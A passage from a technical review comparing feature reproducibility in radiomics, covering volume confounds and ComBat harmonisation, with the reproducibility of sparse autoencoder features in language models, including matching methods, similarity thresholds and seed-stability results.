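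Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, investigated what the signature was measuring. They refitted it on the original lung cancer patients and applied it to 527 people with head and neck cancer. Then they randomly rearranged the voxels in the images, which destroyed the texture but left the tumour outlines in place. The concordance index was 0.64 with both the original and the rearranged images. Tumour volume alone also scored 0.64, and three of the four features correlated with volume at between 0.76 and 0.99.

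The formulas explain part of this. The intensity feature is energy, the sum of squared densities, which grows with the number of voxels. The texture feature, grey-level non-uniformity, grows in the same way. It counts runs of neighbouring voxels that fall in the same density bin. If there are $n_i$ runs in bin $i$, its value is

$$\frac{\sum_i n_i^2}{\sum_i n_i}$$

A tumour twice as large with the same texture has about twice as many runs in every bin. The numerator quadruples and the denominator doubles, so the feature doubles. Rearranging the voxels changes the runs, but larger tumours still have more of them.

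A feature that tracks tumour volume gets a high ICC because tumours vary so much in size, and volume also predicts survival. A search for features that are both stable and predictive is therefore likely to select proxies for volume, even if most of the original features have little to do with it. In *Exploration and validation of radiomics signature as an independent prognostic biomarker* (2017), a study of throat cancer, 69 of 485 features from one type of MRI had a correlation with tumour volume of at least 0.90, while 300 had a correlation of 0.25 or less.

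Putz and Fietkau caution against dismissing the signature altogether. Its developers had compared it with volume, and adding it to volume raised the concordance index by 0.01 to 0.03 in the three outside groups, a small gain for a signature meant to capture the internal texture of tumours. The shape feature, compactness, was only weakly related to volume and added some information of its own.

Later models often depend on volume, but this is not inevitable. In *Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer* (2023), the predictions of two models built on hand-designed features correlated with volume at 0.79 and 0.85. The predictions of the best image-only model correlated with volume at 0.22, and that model separated patients better than volume did.

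A list of features that are stable in one group of patients may also be of little use for another. van Timmeren, Leijenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Test–Retest Data for Radiomics Feature Stability Analysis*, compared 27 lung cancer patients, scanned twice within 15 minutes, with 40 rectal cancer patients, scanned twice 5 to 19 days apart. Of 542 features, 234 had a concordance above 0.85 in the lung patients. Only nine did in the rectal patients, and eight of those were among the 234.

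The two groups differed in organ, time between scans, scanner and slice thickness, so the comparison can't identify the cause. Some of the tumours may also have changed between scans, in which case a feature that changed with them was correctly measuring the change. The rankings overlapped somewhat. Of the 100 most stable features in the lung patients, 36 were also among the 100 most stable in the rectal patients, about twice the 18 expected by chance. But a team that reused the whole list of stable features from the lung patients would have kept 226 that were unstable in the rectal patients.

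### Adjusting the values with ComBat

ComBat, a method first used to combine gene-expression data from different laboratories, keeps the features and adjusts their values. It relies on a model in which a scanner can shift a feature's values and stretch them, but nothing else. For patient $j$ on scanner $i$, the value of a feature is

$$Y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta X_{ij} + \gamma_i + \delta_i\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

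Here $\alpha$ is the overall average, $X_{ij}$ contains known facts about the patient, such as the stage of the cancer, and $\beta$ is the effect of those facts on the feature. The scanner adds the constant $\gamma_i$ and multiplies the remaining variation, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, by $\delta_i$. ComBat estimates these quantities and removes the scanner's contribution:

$$Y^{\text{ComBat}}_{ij} = \frac{Y_{ij} - \hat\alpha - \hat\beta X_{ij} - \gamma_i^*}{\delta_i^*} + \hat\alpha + \hat\beta X_{ij}$$

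Suppose a feature has a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 4 at one hospital, and the common scale has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3. If we leave out facts about the patients, the hospital's scanner appears to add 2 and to stretch the values by a factor of 4/3. A patient with a value of 18 then gets

$$\frac{18 - 12 - 2}{4/3} + 12 = 15$$

The patient was one standard deviation above the hospital's average and is now one standard deviation above the common average.

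This is the right correction only if the scanner caused the difference. Suppose two hospitals have identical scanners and the same number of patients, but hospital A treats more advanced cancers. The feature rises as the disease progresses, so it averages 14 at A and 10 at B, with the same spread at both. ComBat subtracts 2 from every value at A and adds 2 to every value at B. A patient at A whose value was 13 now has 11, and a patient at B whose value was 11 now has 13. The original measurements were correct, so the adjustment has put the two patients in the wrong order.

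Including the stage of the cancer in $X_{ij}$ can prevent this, as long as both hospitals treat some patients at the same stages. If A sees only late cancers and B only early ones, the effects of stage and scanner can't be distinguished. *Site effects how-to and when* therefore recommends that patient characteristics overlap between sites. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that radiomics researchers often can't list in advance all the biological differences that affect a feature, because they are still trying to find them.

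Ibrahim and colleagues avoided the problem by testing ComBat on their phantom, which was the same object in every scan. The adjustment raised the range of reproducible features from 8–78 to 14–80 out of 91, but the benefit varied greatly from pair to pair:

| Pair of scans | Main differences | Before ComBat | After ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Philips scans | exposure, by 15% | 78 | 80 |
| Two GE scans | scanner model, exposure, pixel size (0.78 and 0.98 mm) | 17 | 54 |
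| GE and Philips | pixel size (0.49 and 1.04 mm), kernel, slice thickness | 8 | 14 |

The formula for the concordance correlation coefficient helps to explain the pattern. For two sets of readings with means $m_1$ and $m_2$, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $r$, it is

$$\frac{2 r s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + (m_1 - m_2)^2}$$

ComBat makes the means and standard deviations roughly equal, which reduces the expression to $r$. A feature can therefore reach the required 0.90 only if its values on the two scanners already had a correlation of about 0.90. If one scanner blurs fine detail and this affects some materials much more than others, the correlation falls, and shifting or rescaling the values cannot restore it.

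Earlier studies had reported that almost all features became usable after ComBat. Mali and colleagues point out that these studies compared the distribution of values at each site, not individual subjects' values. If three patients score 1, 2 and 3 on one scanner and 3, 2 and 1 on another, the two distributions are identical, but the feature is useless for telling the patients apart.

ComBat is also awkward to use in a clinic. Its estimates are unreliable when there are few patients. *Site effects how-to and when* suggests at least 20 to 30 people per site, and *Empirical assessment of the assumptions of ComBat with diffusion tensor imaging* found that even larger groups were too small for some brain scans. Adding a new patient also means rerunning the adjustment on the full dataset, which changes everyone else's values, as *Comparison of different approaches to manage multi-site magnetic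 resonance spectroscopy* describes.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose scanning a phantom at each hospital, estimating the shift and stretch from those scans, and applying them to patient data. Any difference in the phantom's measurements between hospitals must then come from the equipment, and the correction stays fixed when new patients arrive. But a phantom isn't made of tissue, and Mali and colleagues cite a comparison in which no feature had the same values in a phantom as in lung tumours. A correction that works for the phantom may therefore not suit a patient.

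Ibrahim and colleagues still consider common scanning protocols the most important remedy. Hospitals have not widely adopted them. *Radiomics-Driven Tumor Prognosis Prediction Across Imaging Modalities* (Huang, Law and Tam, 2025) lists inconsistent data and lack of standardisation as the main obstacles to using radiomics in the clinic.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Several of these situations have approximate counterparts in work on language models. This is an analogy, so researchers can use it to get ideas for what to test, but not to predict how many features will stay stable after a change.

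| Radiomics | Closest counterpart in language models |
|---|---|
| New scanner or settings | New kinds of input, or a successor model, with the old dictionary |
| Different feature software | A dictionary trained with a new seed |
| A texture feature that mostly tracks tumour volume | A feature with an interesting label that mostly tracks text length |
| Sicker patients at one hospital | More harmful requests in one product's traffic |
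| ComBat | Rescaling a feature's values for a successor model |

If the "legal citation" feature fires on the same citations in an updated model but half as strongly, doubling its values would repair a monitor that depends on it. ComBat can correct this kind of change. If the feature now fires on different text, rescaling won't repair the monitor.

Rescaling can also hide a real change, as it did with the sicker patients. If an operator resets a monitor's threshold every month so that it flags 1% of messages, the monitor will still flag 1% after harmful requests triple. The operator can avoid this by running one fixed set of texts through the old and new models and setting the threshold from the results, much as hospitals can scan the same phantom. AI researchers have an advantage because they can use real text and repeat the test as often as they like.

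The biggest difference between the fields is that radiomics researchers fix their formulas in advance, while SAE features are learned during training. The IBSI organisers could calculate the correct contrast of an 80-voxel image by hand and tell a team that its software was wrong, but nobody can do that for an SAE feature. If a feature is missing from a second dictionary, there may be no mistake in either dictionary. If researchers all used one dictionary, their results would be comparable, but that wouldn't show that its features are the right ones.

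A successor model also differs from a new scanner because further training changes the model itself, whereas changing scanners leaves the tumour as it was. The rectal cancer patients are a closer comparison, since their tumours had days or weeks to change between scans. When a feature behaves differently in a successor, the old dictionary may no longer fit the model, or the model may really have changed how it represents the concept.

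In both fields, a feature is stable only to a particular change in a particular population, which for a language model means the texts used in the test. "The legal citation feature is stable" is therefore too vague to check, but others can test the claim that "the feature reappeared in nine of ten dictionaries trained on web text with different seeds." That result still provides no evidence about how the feature behaves on German judgments or in the chat version of the model.

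## How can one tell whether two learned features are the same?

A claim such as "the feature reappeared in nine of ten dictionaries" needs a rule for when two features count as the same. Unlike radiomic features, SAE features have no agreed formulas to identify them, and their order in a dictionary is arbitrary.

Researchers usually pair each feature with one in the other dictionary that has a similar direction, and call the feature shared if the two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Where researchers have checked, pairs that meet this threshold mostly fire on the same tokens, and language models describe them in similar words. But a pair just below 0.7 isn't necessarily unrelated, and two features can have almost identical directions even though one never fires when it should.

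### Matching two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose use a thought experiment to show why researchers must match up the features of two SAEs before comparing them. Suppose the features of an SAE are reordered, with each feature's encoder weights and decoder direction moved together to a new position. The reordered SAE computes the same thing and contains the same features, but comparing it with the original position by position would find almost no agreement.

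The length of a direction is arbitrary as well. Doubling the length of the "legal citation" direction and halving its values leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Cosine similarity ignores length:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Researchers calculate this for every pair of features from the two dictionaries, then choose partners in one of two ways.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in dictionary A with the feature in dictionary B that has the highest cosine similarity to it, so several features in A can share a partner. The average similarity across these pairs is the mean maximum cosine similarity, which *Aligned Training* (2026) uses to measure stability across seeds.

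In one-to-one matching, each feature in B can be a partner only once, and the goal is the pairing with the highest total similarity. Nobody can check every pairing, since even 20 features allow more than two quintillion. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the dictionary size. For two dictionaries of 65,536 features, this took Song and colleagues a few hours. They call the average similarity of the resulting pairs the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

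$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{|a_i \cdot a'_j|}{\lVert a_i \rVert\,\lVert a'_j \rVert}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are feature directions, $n$ is the number of features in each dictionary, and $M$ is a one-to-one pairing. The absolute value in the numerator removes the sign, so a direction and its exact opposite count as a perfect match.

### A worked example

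Suppose two dictionaries have three features each, with these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs A1 with B1 (0.95) and both A2 and A3 with B2 (0.72 and 0.75). All three scores exceed 0.7, and their mean is 0.81.

One-to-one matching can use B2 only once. Pairing A2 with B2 leaves B3 for A3, for a total similarity of 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02. Pairing A3 with B2 leaves B3 for A2, for a total of 0.75 + 0.68 = 1.43, so the matching chooses these pairs. The similarities for A1, A2 and A3 are then 0.95, 0.68 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.79, and only two of the three features count as shared.

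Nearest-neighbour matching can also give a different result when run in the other direction. Starting from B, the highest values are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.68, so only two of the three features count as shared, instead of all three. To address this, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the two directions when it computes the mean.

On real dictionaries of equal size, nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching give almost the same results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the sets of features that each rule counted as matched. The number of features in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, was 0.978. Paulo and Belrose also found that the share of shared features was essentially the same under both rules, because most features' one-to-one partner is their nearest neighbour.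 Gerasimov and colleagues chose nearest-neighbour matching because it requires much less computing and gives each feature its own result.

The results of nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching can differ more when one dictionary is larger than the other. Bricken and colleagues' small dictionary had one base64 feature where their larger one had three. If all three pointed close enough to the original, nearest-neighbour matching would count them all as shared, but one-to-one matching could pair only one of them with it. Nearest-neighbour matching is better for testing whether a concept is represented at all, and one-to-one matching is better for testing whether two dictionaries divide concepts up in the same way.

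Both averages can hide differences between individual features. If every feature has a counterpart with a similarity of 0.72, the mean is 0.72 and all of them are shared. If 60% of features have a counterpart at 0.98 and the rest have one at 0.33, the mean is still 0.72, but 40% of the features have no close counterpart. Paulo and Belrose's similarities look more like the second case, with one cluster of high values and another of low ones.

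### From two runs to many

Comparing two runs gives only a yes or no for each feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, changing only the seed. They took one SAE as the anchor and estimated a reappearance probability for each of its features:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left\{ \max_j \cos\!\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\right) \geq 0.7 \right\}$$

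In this formula, $e_i^{(0)}$ and $e_j^{(k)}$ are the directions of feature $i$ in the anchor and feature $j$ in run $k$, and $N$ is the number of other runs, here 95. The expression in braces counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. If the "legal citation" feature had a close counterpart in 76 of the 95 runs, its reappearance probability would be 0.80. They call a feature stable if this probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

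With fewer runs, "stable" has a looser meaning. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, mostly trained three SAEs per setting and called a feature stable if it had a counterpart in both of the others. A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.80 would pass that test 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), though Gerasimov and colleagues require a probability of 0.95.

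The share of stable features also depends on whether researchers count features that never fire. In one of Lim and colleagues' settings, 69% of features never fired. About 16% of the features that did fire were stable, compared with 3.4% of all features.

### What a cosine similarity of 0.7 means

Random directions in the 768 dimensions of a GPT-2 activation are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a cosine similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise between them by chance. Their cosine similarities have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$, which puts 0.7 more than 19 standard deviations from zero. Even the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature would typically reach only about 0.14. In two dimensions, by comparison, two random directions would be within the corresponding angle of about 46 degrees roughly a quarter of the time.

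Chance agreement is higher in smaller models. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports a mean maximum cosine similarity of 0.73 in a small model with 128-dimensional activations. This was only 2.44 times the chance level, so the chance level was about 0.30. In Pythia-410M, a larger model, scores reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level. Scores from models of different widths are therefore hard to compare unless researchers also report the score for random directions.

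The chance level also helps to detect SAEs that have learned less than they seem to. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs whose reconstruction appeared to have stopped improving while the similarity between their dictionaries was still within 1.5% of chance. A high similarity score can also mislead. In one of Liu's training runs, the similarity jumped to 0.888 and then fell below the baseline. The jump came from a procedure that resets features that have stopped firing, not from anything the dictionaries had learned.

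Random directions may be too easy a comparison, because real features cluster in some regions and could match by accident. Lim and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating one whole dictionary, which keeps the angles between its features but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No pair reached 0.7 after the rotation. This test may still underestimate accidental matches somewhat, since a rotated dictionary no longer points towards the regions that the model's activations occupy.

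A pair of features with cosine similarity above 0.7 is thus very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the two can be far from identical. At 0.7, only about half (0.49) of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Two features can also each match a third without matching each other. If features in two runs are each 45 degrees from an anchor feature, on opposite sides of it, they are 90 degrees apart. Both count as the anchor feature reappearing, although their cosine similarity with each other is zero.

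Similarity scores have no natural break at exactly 0.7. In Paulo and Belrose's data, pairs that matched by both encoder and decoder had an average similarity of 0.72, so many plausible pairs must fall just below the threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that a stricter one leaves fewer stable features but doesn't change the ranking of SAE types by stability. A fixed threshold is therefore good enough for comparing training methods, but a figure like "60% of features are shared" depends partly on the threshold.

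Lim and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each value of $k$, based on similarities between randomly chosen features. At $k = 256$, this raised the share of matched features from 1.0–4.4% to 12.6–15%. The fixed threshold had been too strict in that setting, but few features matched with either threshold.

### A best match need not be a close match

A feature's encoder weights, which determine when it fires, start out aligned with its decoder direction but can diverge from it during training. Paulo and Belrose therefore match the dictionaries twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same feature and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

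Agreement on the partner is a much weaker requirement than the other, because one-to-one matching gives every feature a partner, even if the match is poor. If the best candidate for a feature has a similarity of 0.45 and all the others are below 0.10, both matchings will probably pair the feature with that candidate, even though their directions are 63 degrees apart.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how large the gap can be. They trained SAEs on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and matched each one to an SAE trained on 500 million tokens:

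| Training tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Both similarities also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The written descriptions of individual pairs show why the stricter rule is useful. In one pair with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the smaller training run fired on words about cancer and medical research, while its partner fired on mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with an average similarity above 0.8, both features fired on comparative adjectives and adverbs. These single examples don't show how common such mismatches are.

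Some of the agreement on partners may also arise because the SAEs started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, both features have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about earlier work that matched features across layers of Gemma 2, where every SAE started from the same seed.

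### Do matched features fire on the same text?

Researchers can calculate cosine similarity from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that it therefore can't show whether two features are active on the same tokens or whether one affects the other. In a small Pythia model, they looked for cases where features in one layer strongly influenced a feature in the next. In 88% of these cases, none of the influencing features had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the feature they influenced. This shows that similar directions are a poor guide to cause and effect. It doesn't show that the threshold misses 88% of shared features, because one feature can influence another without representing the same concept.

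A more direct check is to run the model on new text and correlate the values of the two features across tokens. Lim and colleagues did this for the stable features of Pythia-70m, using 1.31 million tokens. The median correlation between a feature and its best match in another run was 0.90. They also correlated each feature with its second-best match, with its nearest neighbour in its own dictionary, and with a random feature that fired equally often. None of these comparisons had a median correlation above 0.03. This is strong evidence that the best match is usually the same feature and not just a nearby one.

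But Lim and colleagues tested only features that had already passed 0.7 in every other run, so their result supports the features that the rule accepts and provides no evidence about those it rejects. A feature whose best match has a cosine similarity of 0.65 might still fire on the same tokens as that match. Correlation also depends on the text sampled, so a sample with no court opinions can't show whether two legal citation features agree. Correlation's advantage is that it still works when the models and dictionaries are both new, as in Bricken and colleagues' comparison.

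Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows that features can have similar directions without firing on the same inputs. Bal built a toy model with known concepts, trained SAEs on it, and looked for the SAE feature closest in direction to each concept. In a well-trained SAE, 22 concepts had a match at 0.90 or above, but for two of them the matched feature never fired when the concept was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, this happened for 17 of 22.

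Part of the cause is that the toy model stores some pairs of concepts as opposite directions along a single line. If matching ignores the sign, one SAE feature on that line matches both concepts almost perfectly. But SAE feature values can't be negative, so the feature fires for one concept and stays at zero for the other. A monitor reading that feature would miss the second concept. PW-MCC also ignores the sign, but the formula for reappearance probability keeps it and would reject an exact opposite.

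It is unclear how often this happens in real language models. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2. Only seven had a close match, too few to estimate a rate, and one of those seven matched features failed to fire. The test also showed that nearest-neighbour matching without a threshold can mislead, since a handful of features were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

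Two features that fire together may still do different things in the model. Lim and colleagues note that testing this would require intervening on the features. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) runs one such test by replacing a feature with its match and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. If they become only slightly worse, that suggests the two features are interchangeable, although replacing a feature that rarely fires would also have little effect. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with longer training, features come to agree in direction before they agree in firing and function, so it makes sense to measure all three.

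### Comparing written explanations

Many people who use a dictionary read only the descriptions that a language model has written for its features, and never look at the directions. Song and colleagues tested whether closely matched features also get similar descriptions. They matched two TopK dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M, sampled 20 pairs from each range of cosine similarity, and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10.

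| Cosine similarity | Average similarity of descriptions | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 to 1.00 | 8.28 | 83% |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.12 | 9% |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 3.27 | 6% |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 2.19 | 2% |
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.71 | 0.2% |

The descriptions become more alike as the directions do, with the largest jump between the top two ranges. But the top range contains 83% of the pairs and stretches from 0.58 to 1. Its average of 8.28 therefore doesn't show whether pairs at 0.65 are much worse than pairs at 0.75, which someone choosing a threshold would want to know.

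Descriptions can also be too vague to tell features apart. "Punctuation marks" could describe both a feature for commas and one for closing brackets. Researchers therefore often score how well a description predicts when its feature fires. For a detection score, a language model reads the description and predicts which texts the feature fires on. The 0.865 for Paulo and Belrose's Supreme Court citation feature is a detection score. For a simulation score, the model uses the description to predict the feature's value on every token.

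These scores depend heavily on how researchers compute them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features repeatedly in each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They summarised the results with the ICC, as radiomics researchers do, but with features in place of patients. In each cell, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

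| What changed | ICC of simulation score | ICC of detection score |
|---|---|---|
| The random sample of example texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| The text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| The model writing the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |

An ICC around zero means that a feature's score in one round barely predicts its score in the next. Some of the effect of changing the text collection may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But the results were worst on average when a new random sample was drawn from the same collection, which should make little difference. As in radiomics, the ICC may also be low because the features were all about equally good. Even so, a researcher who picks the ten best-explained features from one sample can expect a largely different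 ten from another.

The descriptions stayed similar in wording while their scores varied widely. This is mildly reassuring for Song and colleagues' comparison, which used the similarity of descriptions, not their scores. It may also mean that the similarity measures van der Ben and colleagues used are too lenient to detect important differences.

A high detection score doesn't show that a feature will reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The SAEs' features could get high detection scores, but few of them reappeared under a new seed across a wide range of thresholds.

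## How many features reappear when a dictionary is trained again?

When researchers retrain an SAE and change only the seed, usually between 30% and 75% of its features reappear, though individual results range from under 2% to about 80%. The results vary partly because researchers differ in how strictly they define a match. Much of the rest of the variation comes from the settings, especially how many features the SAE may use per activation and how much text it trains on. Features that almost never fire are the least likely to reappear. More training helps, but in one experiment about 8% of features still hardly ever reappeared after 10 billion tokens.

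### From two seeds to ninety-six

The first results were encouraging. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 and found that two seeds gave similar features. But when they trained SAEs only to preserve GPT-2's final predictions, not to rebuild the activation, the features differed greatly between seeds, even though these SAEs preserved the predictions about as well as the ordinary ones. When they also required activations in later layers to stay close to the originals, the two seeds again gave similar features.

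Paulo and Belrose then tested larger TopK dictionaries and found much less agreement. Their two SAEs for Pythia 160M, the pair from the Supreme Court citations example, had 32,768 features each and were trained on 8 billion tokens. Only 42% of the features were shared under their strict rule, which is based on both the encoder and the decoder. For two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

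They also trained seven more SAEs on Pythia 160M, for a total of nine. The share of features found in only one dictionary fell from 58% with two runs to about 35% with nine, as some features missing from the second dictionary turned up in later ones. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would still be unmatched after eight attempts (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). The chances must therefore differ greatly between features, and a large group must hardly ever reappear. The best-fitting curve for the decline levelled off above zero, which suggests that some features would stay unmatched even with more seeds.

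Gerasimov and colleagues measured those chances directly with their 96 SAEs for GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features and a $k$ of 64, and was trained on a billion tokens of web text. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% in at most 5% of them. The other 38% lay in between, and the overall average implies that they reappeared in about 60% of runs on average. Most features therefore reappear in nearly every run or almost none, but a sizeable minority reappear in only some.

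Lim and colleagues trained three 8,192-feature SAEs on Pythia-70m for each of three values of $k$. The share of features that reappeared in both other runs was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$. For other models at $k = 64$, the share was 67% for Pythia-160m, 56% for Pythia-410m and 57% for GPT-2.

Song and colleagues reported the most optimistic result. Their TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M averaged a similarity (PW-MCC) of 0.82 across three seeds, and those for Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.79 across two. They concluded that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should routinely report how consistent their features are.

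### Putting the figures on one scale

These results look more contradictory than they are, because the numbers measure different things.

| Study | Model and dictionary size | What the number measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 | features that match one other run by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | features that match one other run by decoder, on average | 75% |
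| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | features that match at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 8,192 | features that match both of two other runs by decoder | 64% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | average similarity of matched pairs | 0.82 |

The 75% and the 52% describe the same SAEs. The 52% is lower only because it counts just the features that reappear in nearly every run. We can estimate how these SAEs would do on the test that Lim and colleagues used. The features in the 52% would almost always pass. A feature that reappears 60% of the time would match both of two other runs about 36% of the time, so the middle group would add roughly 14 percentage points. The total of about 66% is near the top of the 56% to 67% range that Lim and colleagues found at $k = 64$.

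The 0.82 is an average similarity, so it doesn't mean that 82% of features reappeared. In Song and colleagues' breakdown, 83% of pairs had a similarity above 0.58. For the overall average to reach 0.82, at least about two thirds of those pairs must also be above 0.7, the usual threshold. The share of features that pass it is therefore between about 54% and 83%.

That is still more than 42%, and several differences in design probably contribute. Song and colleagues compared only decoder directions, used a dictionary half the size, and took activations from a different place in the model. They also tried six values of $k$, from 20 to 640, and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, which for Pythia-160M was 20. This is a reasonable way to show what is achievable, but it overstates what a typical user would get, since someone who cares mainly about accurate reconstruction would choose a larger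 $k$. Paulo and Belrose, however, trained on 16 times as much text, which should have raised their figure.

Most of these numbers may also be somewhat too high because Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that a shared order probably makes features easier to match. A team that retrains a dictionary on reshuffled text could find fewer of its old features.

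One conflict is harder to explain. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that ordinary TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M shared fewer than 2% of their features across three seeds, at values of $k$ from 40 to 320, while Lim and colleagues found 64% and 56% with the same model and layer. The first paper's stricter matching rule can't be the main reason for the difference, because fewer than 10% of its features matched even by decoder direction alone. Its average similarity between a feature and the closest match was at most 0.32, compared with 0.79 for Lim and colleagues at $k = 64$.

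The dictionaries in the first study were twice as large, but no other experiment suggests that doubling the size has such a large effect. A difference in training, such as the amount or order of the data, seems a more likely cause. Two teams that train the same type of SAE on the same layer can reach opposite conclusions about whether the SAE's features are reproducible.

### The effect of k

Increasing $k$ makes features less reproducible. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 cut the share of stable features from 62% to 50% and raised the share of unstable ones from 5% to 12%. Reconstruction improved, so users who judge an SAE by reconstruction alone will tend to choose settings with less reproducible features. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap at higher $k$.

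The drop at $k = 256$ in Lim and colleagues' results is much steeper than this trend. Dead features, which never fire, are common at that setting but make up only about 1% of the dictionary at $k = 128$. They explain only part of the drop, because few of the live features were stable either. Each Pythia-70m activation contains only 512 numbers, and this SAE could use 256 features to reconstruct them. Few people would choose such a setting in practice, so the 3% figure is weak evidence about ordinary SAEs.

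A very small $k$ can also be a problem. Song and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data in which each data point combined exactly eight known concepts. The SAEs recovered the concepts best at $k = 8$, and recovery fell sharply below that value and more slowly above it. Nobody knows the right number for a real language model, and it probably varies between texts. On Pythia-160M, the smallest value they tried gave the highest consistency, so the best setting might be even lower. On Gemma 2 2B, the best value was 80, ahead of 20 and 40.

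### Dictionary size and layer

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues tested three sizes on three layers of each of three models, and got a less regular pattern. The share of stable features fell between the smallest and largest dictionary in seven of the nine cases and rose in the other two. These five cases show the range:

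| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56% | 55% | 48% |

Larger dictionaries are therefore generally less reproducible, but the effect is weak and depends on the layer. The fall to 32% in Pythia-160M looks more like a training problem than a general effect of size, because the share of unstable features jumped from 10% to 47% when the dictionary doubled in size.

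Small differences between settings deserve little weight, because for layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 features, 45% of features were stable in this comparison and 52% in the main experiment.

The layer can matter as much as the dictionary size. In GPT-2, the share of stable features rose with depth, from 34% at layer 4 to 48% at layer 10 in the smallest dictionaries. In Pythia 160M, Paulo and Belrose found roughly constant overlap across the middle layers and less in the earliest layers and the last one.

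The 30% for Llama 3 8B could reflect the size of the model or the size of its dictionary, which was four times as large as the one for Pythia 160M. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that features become less reproducible as models grow, although the result is sometimes read that way. Gerasimov and colleagues found at least as many stable features in Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, as in the much smaller GPT-2.

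### How often a feature fires

Features that fire often are more likely to reappear. Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs from two TopK runs on Pythia-160M by how often they fired:

| Firings per million tokens | Number of features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
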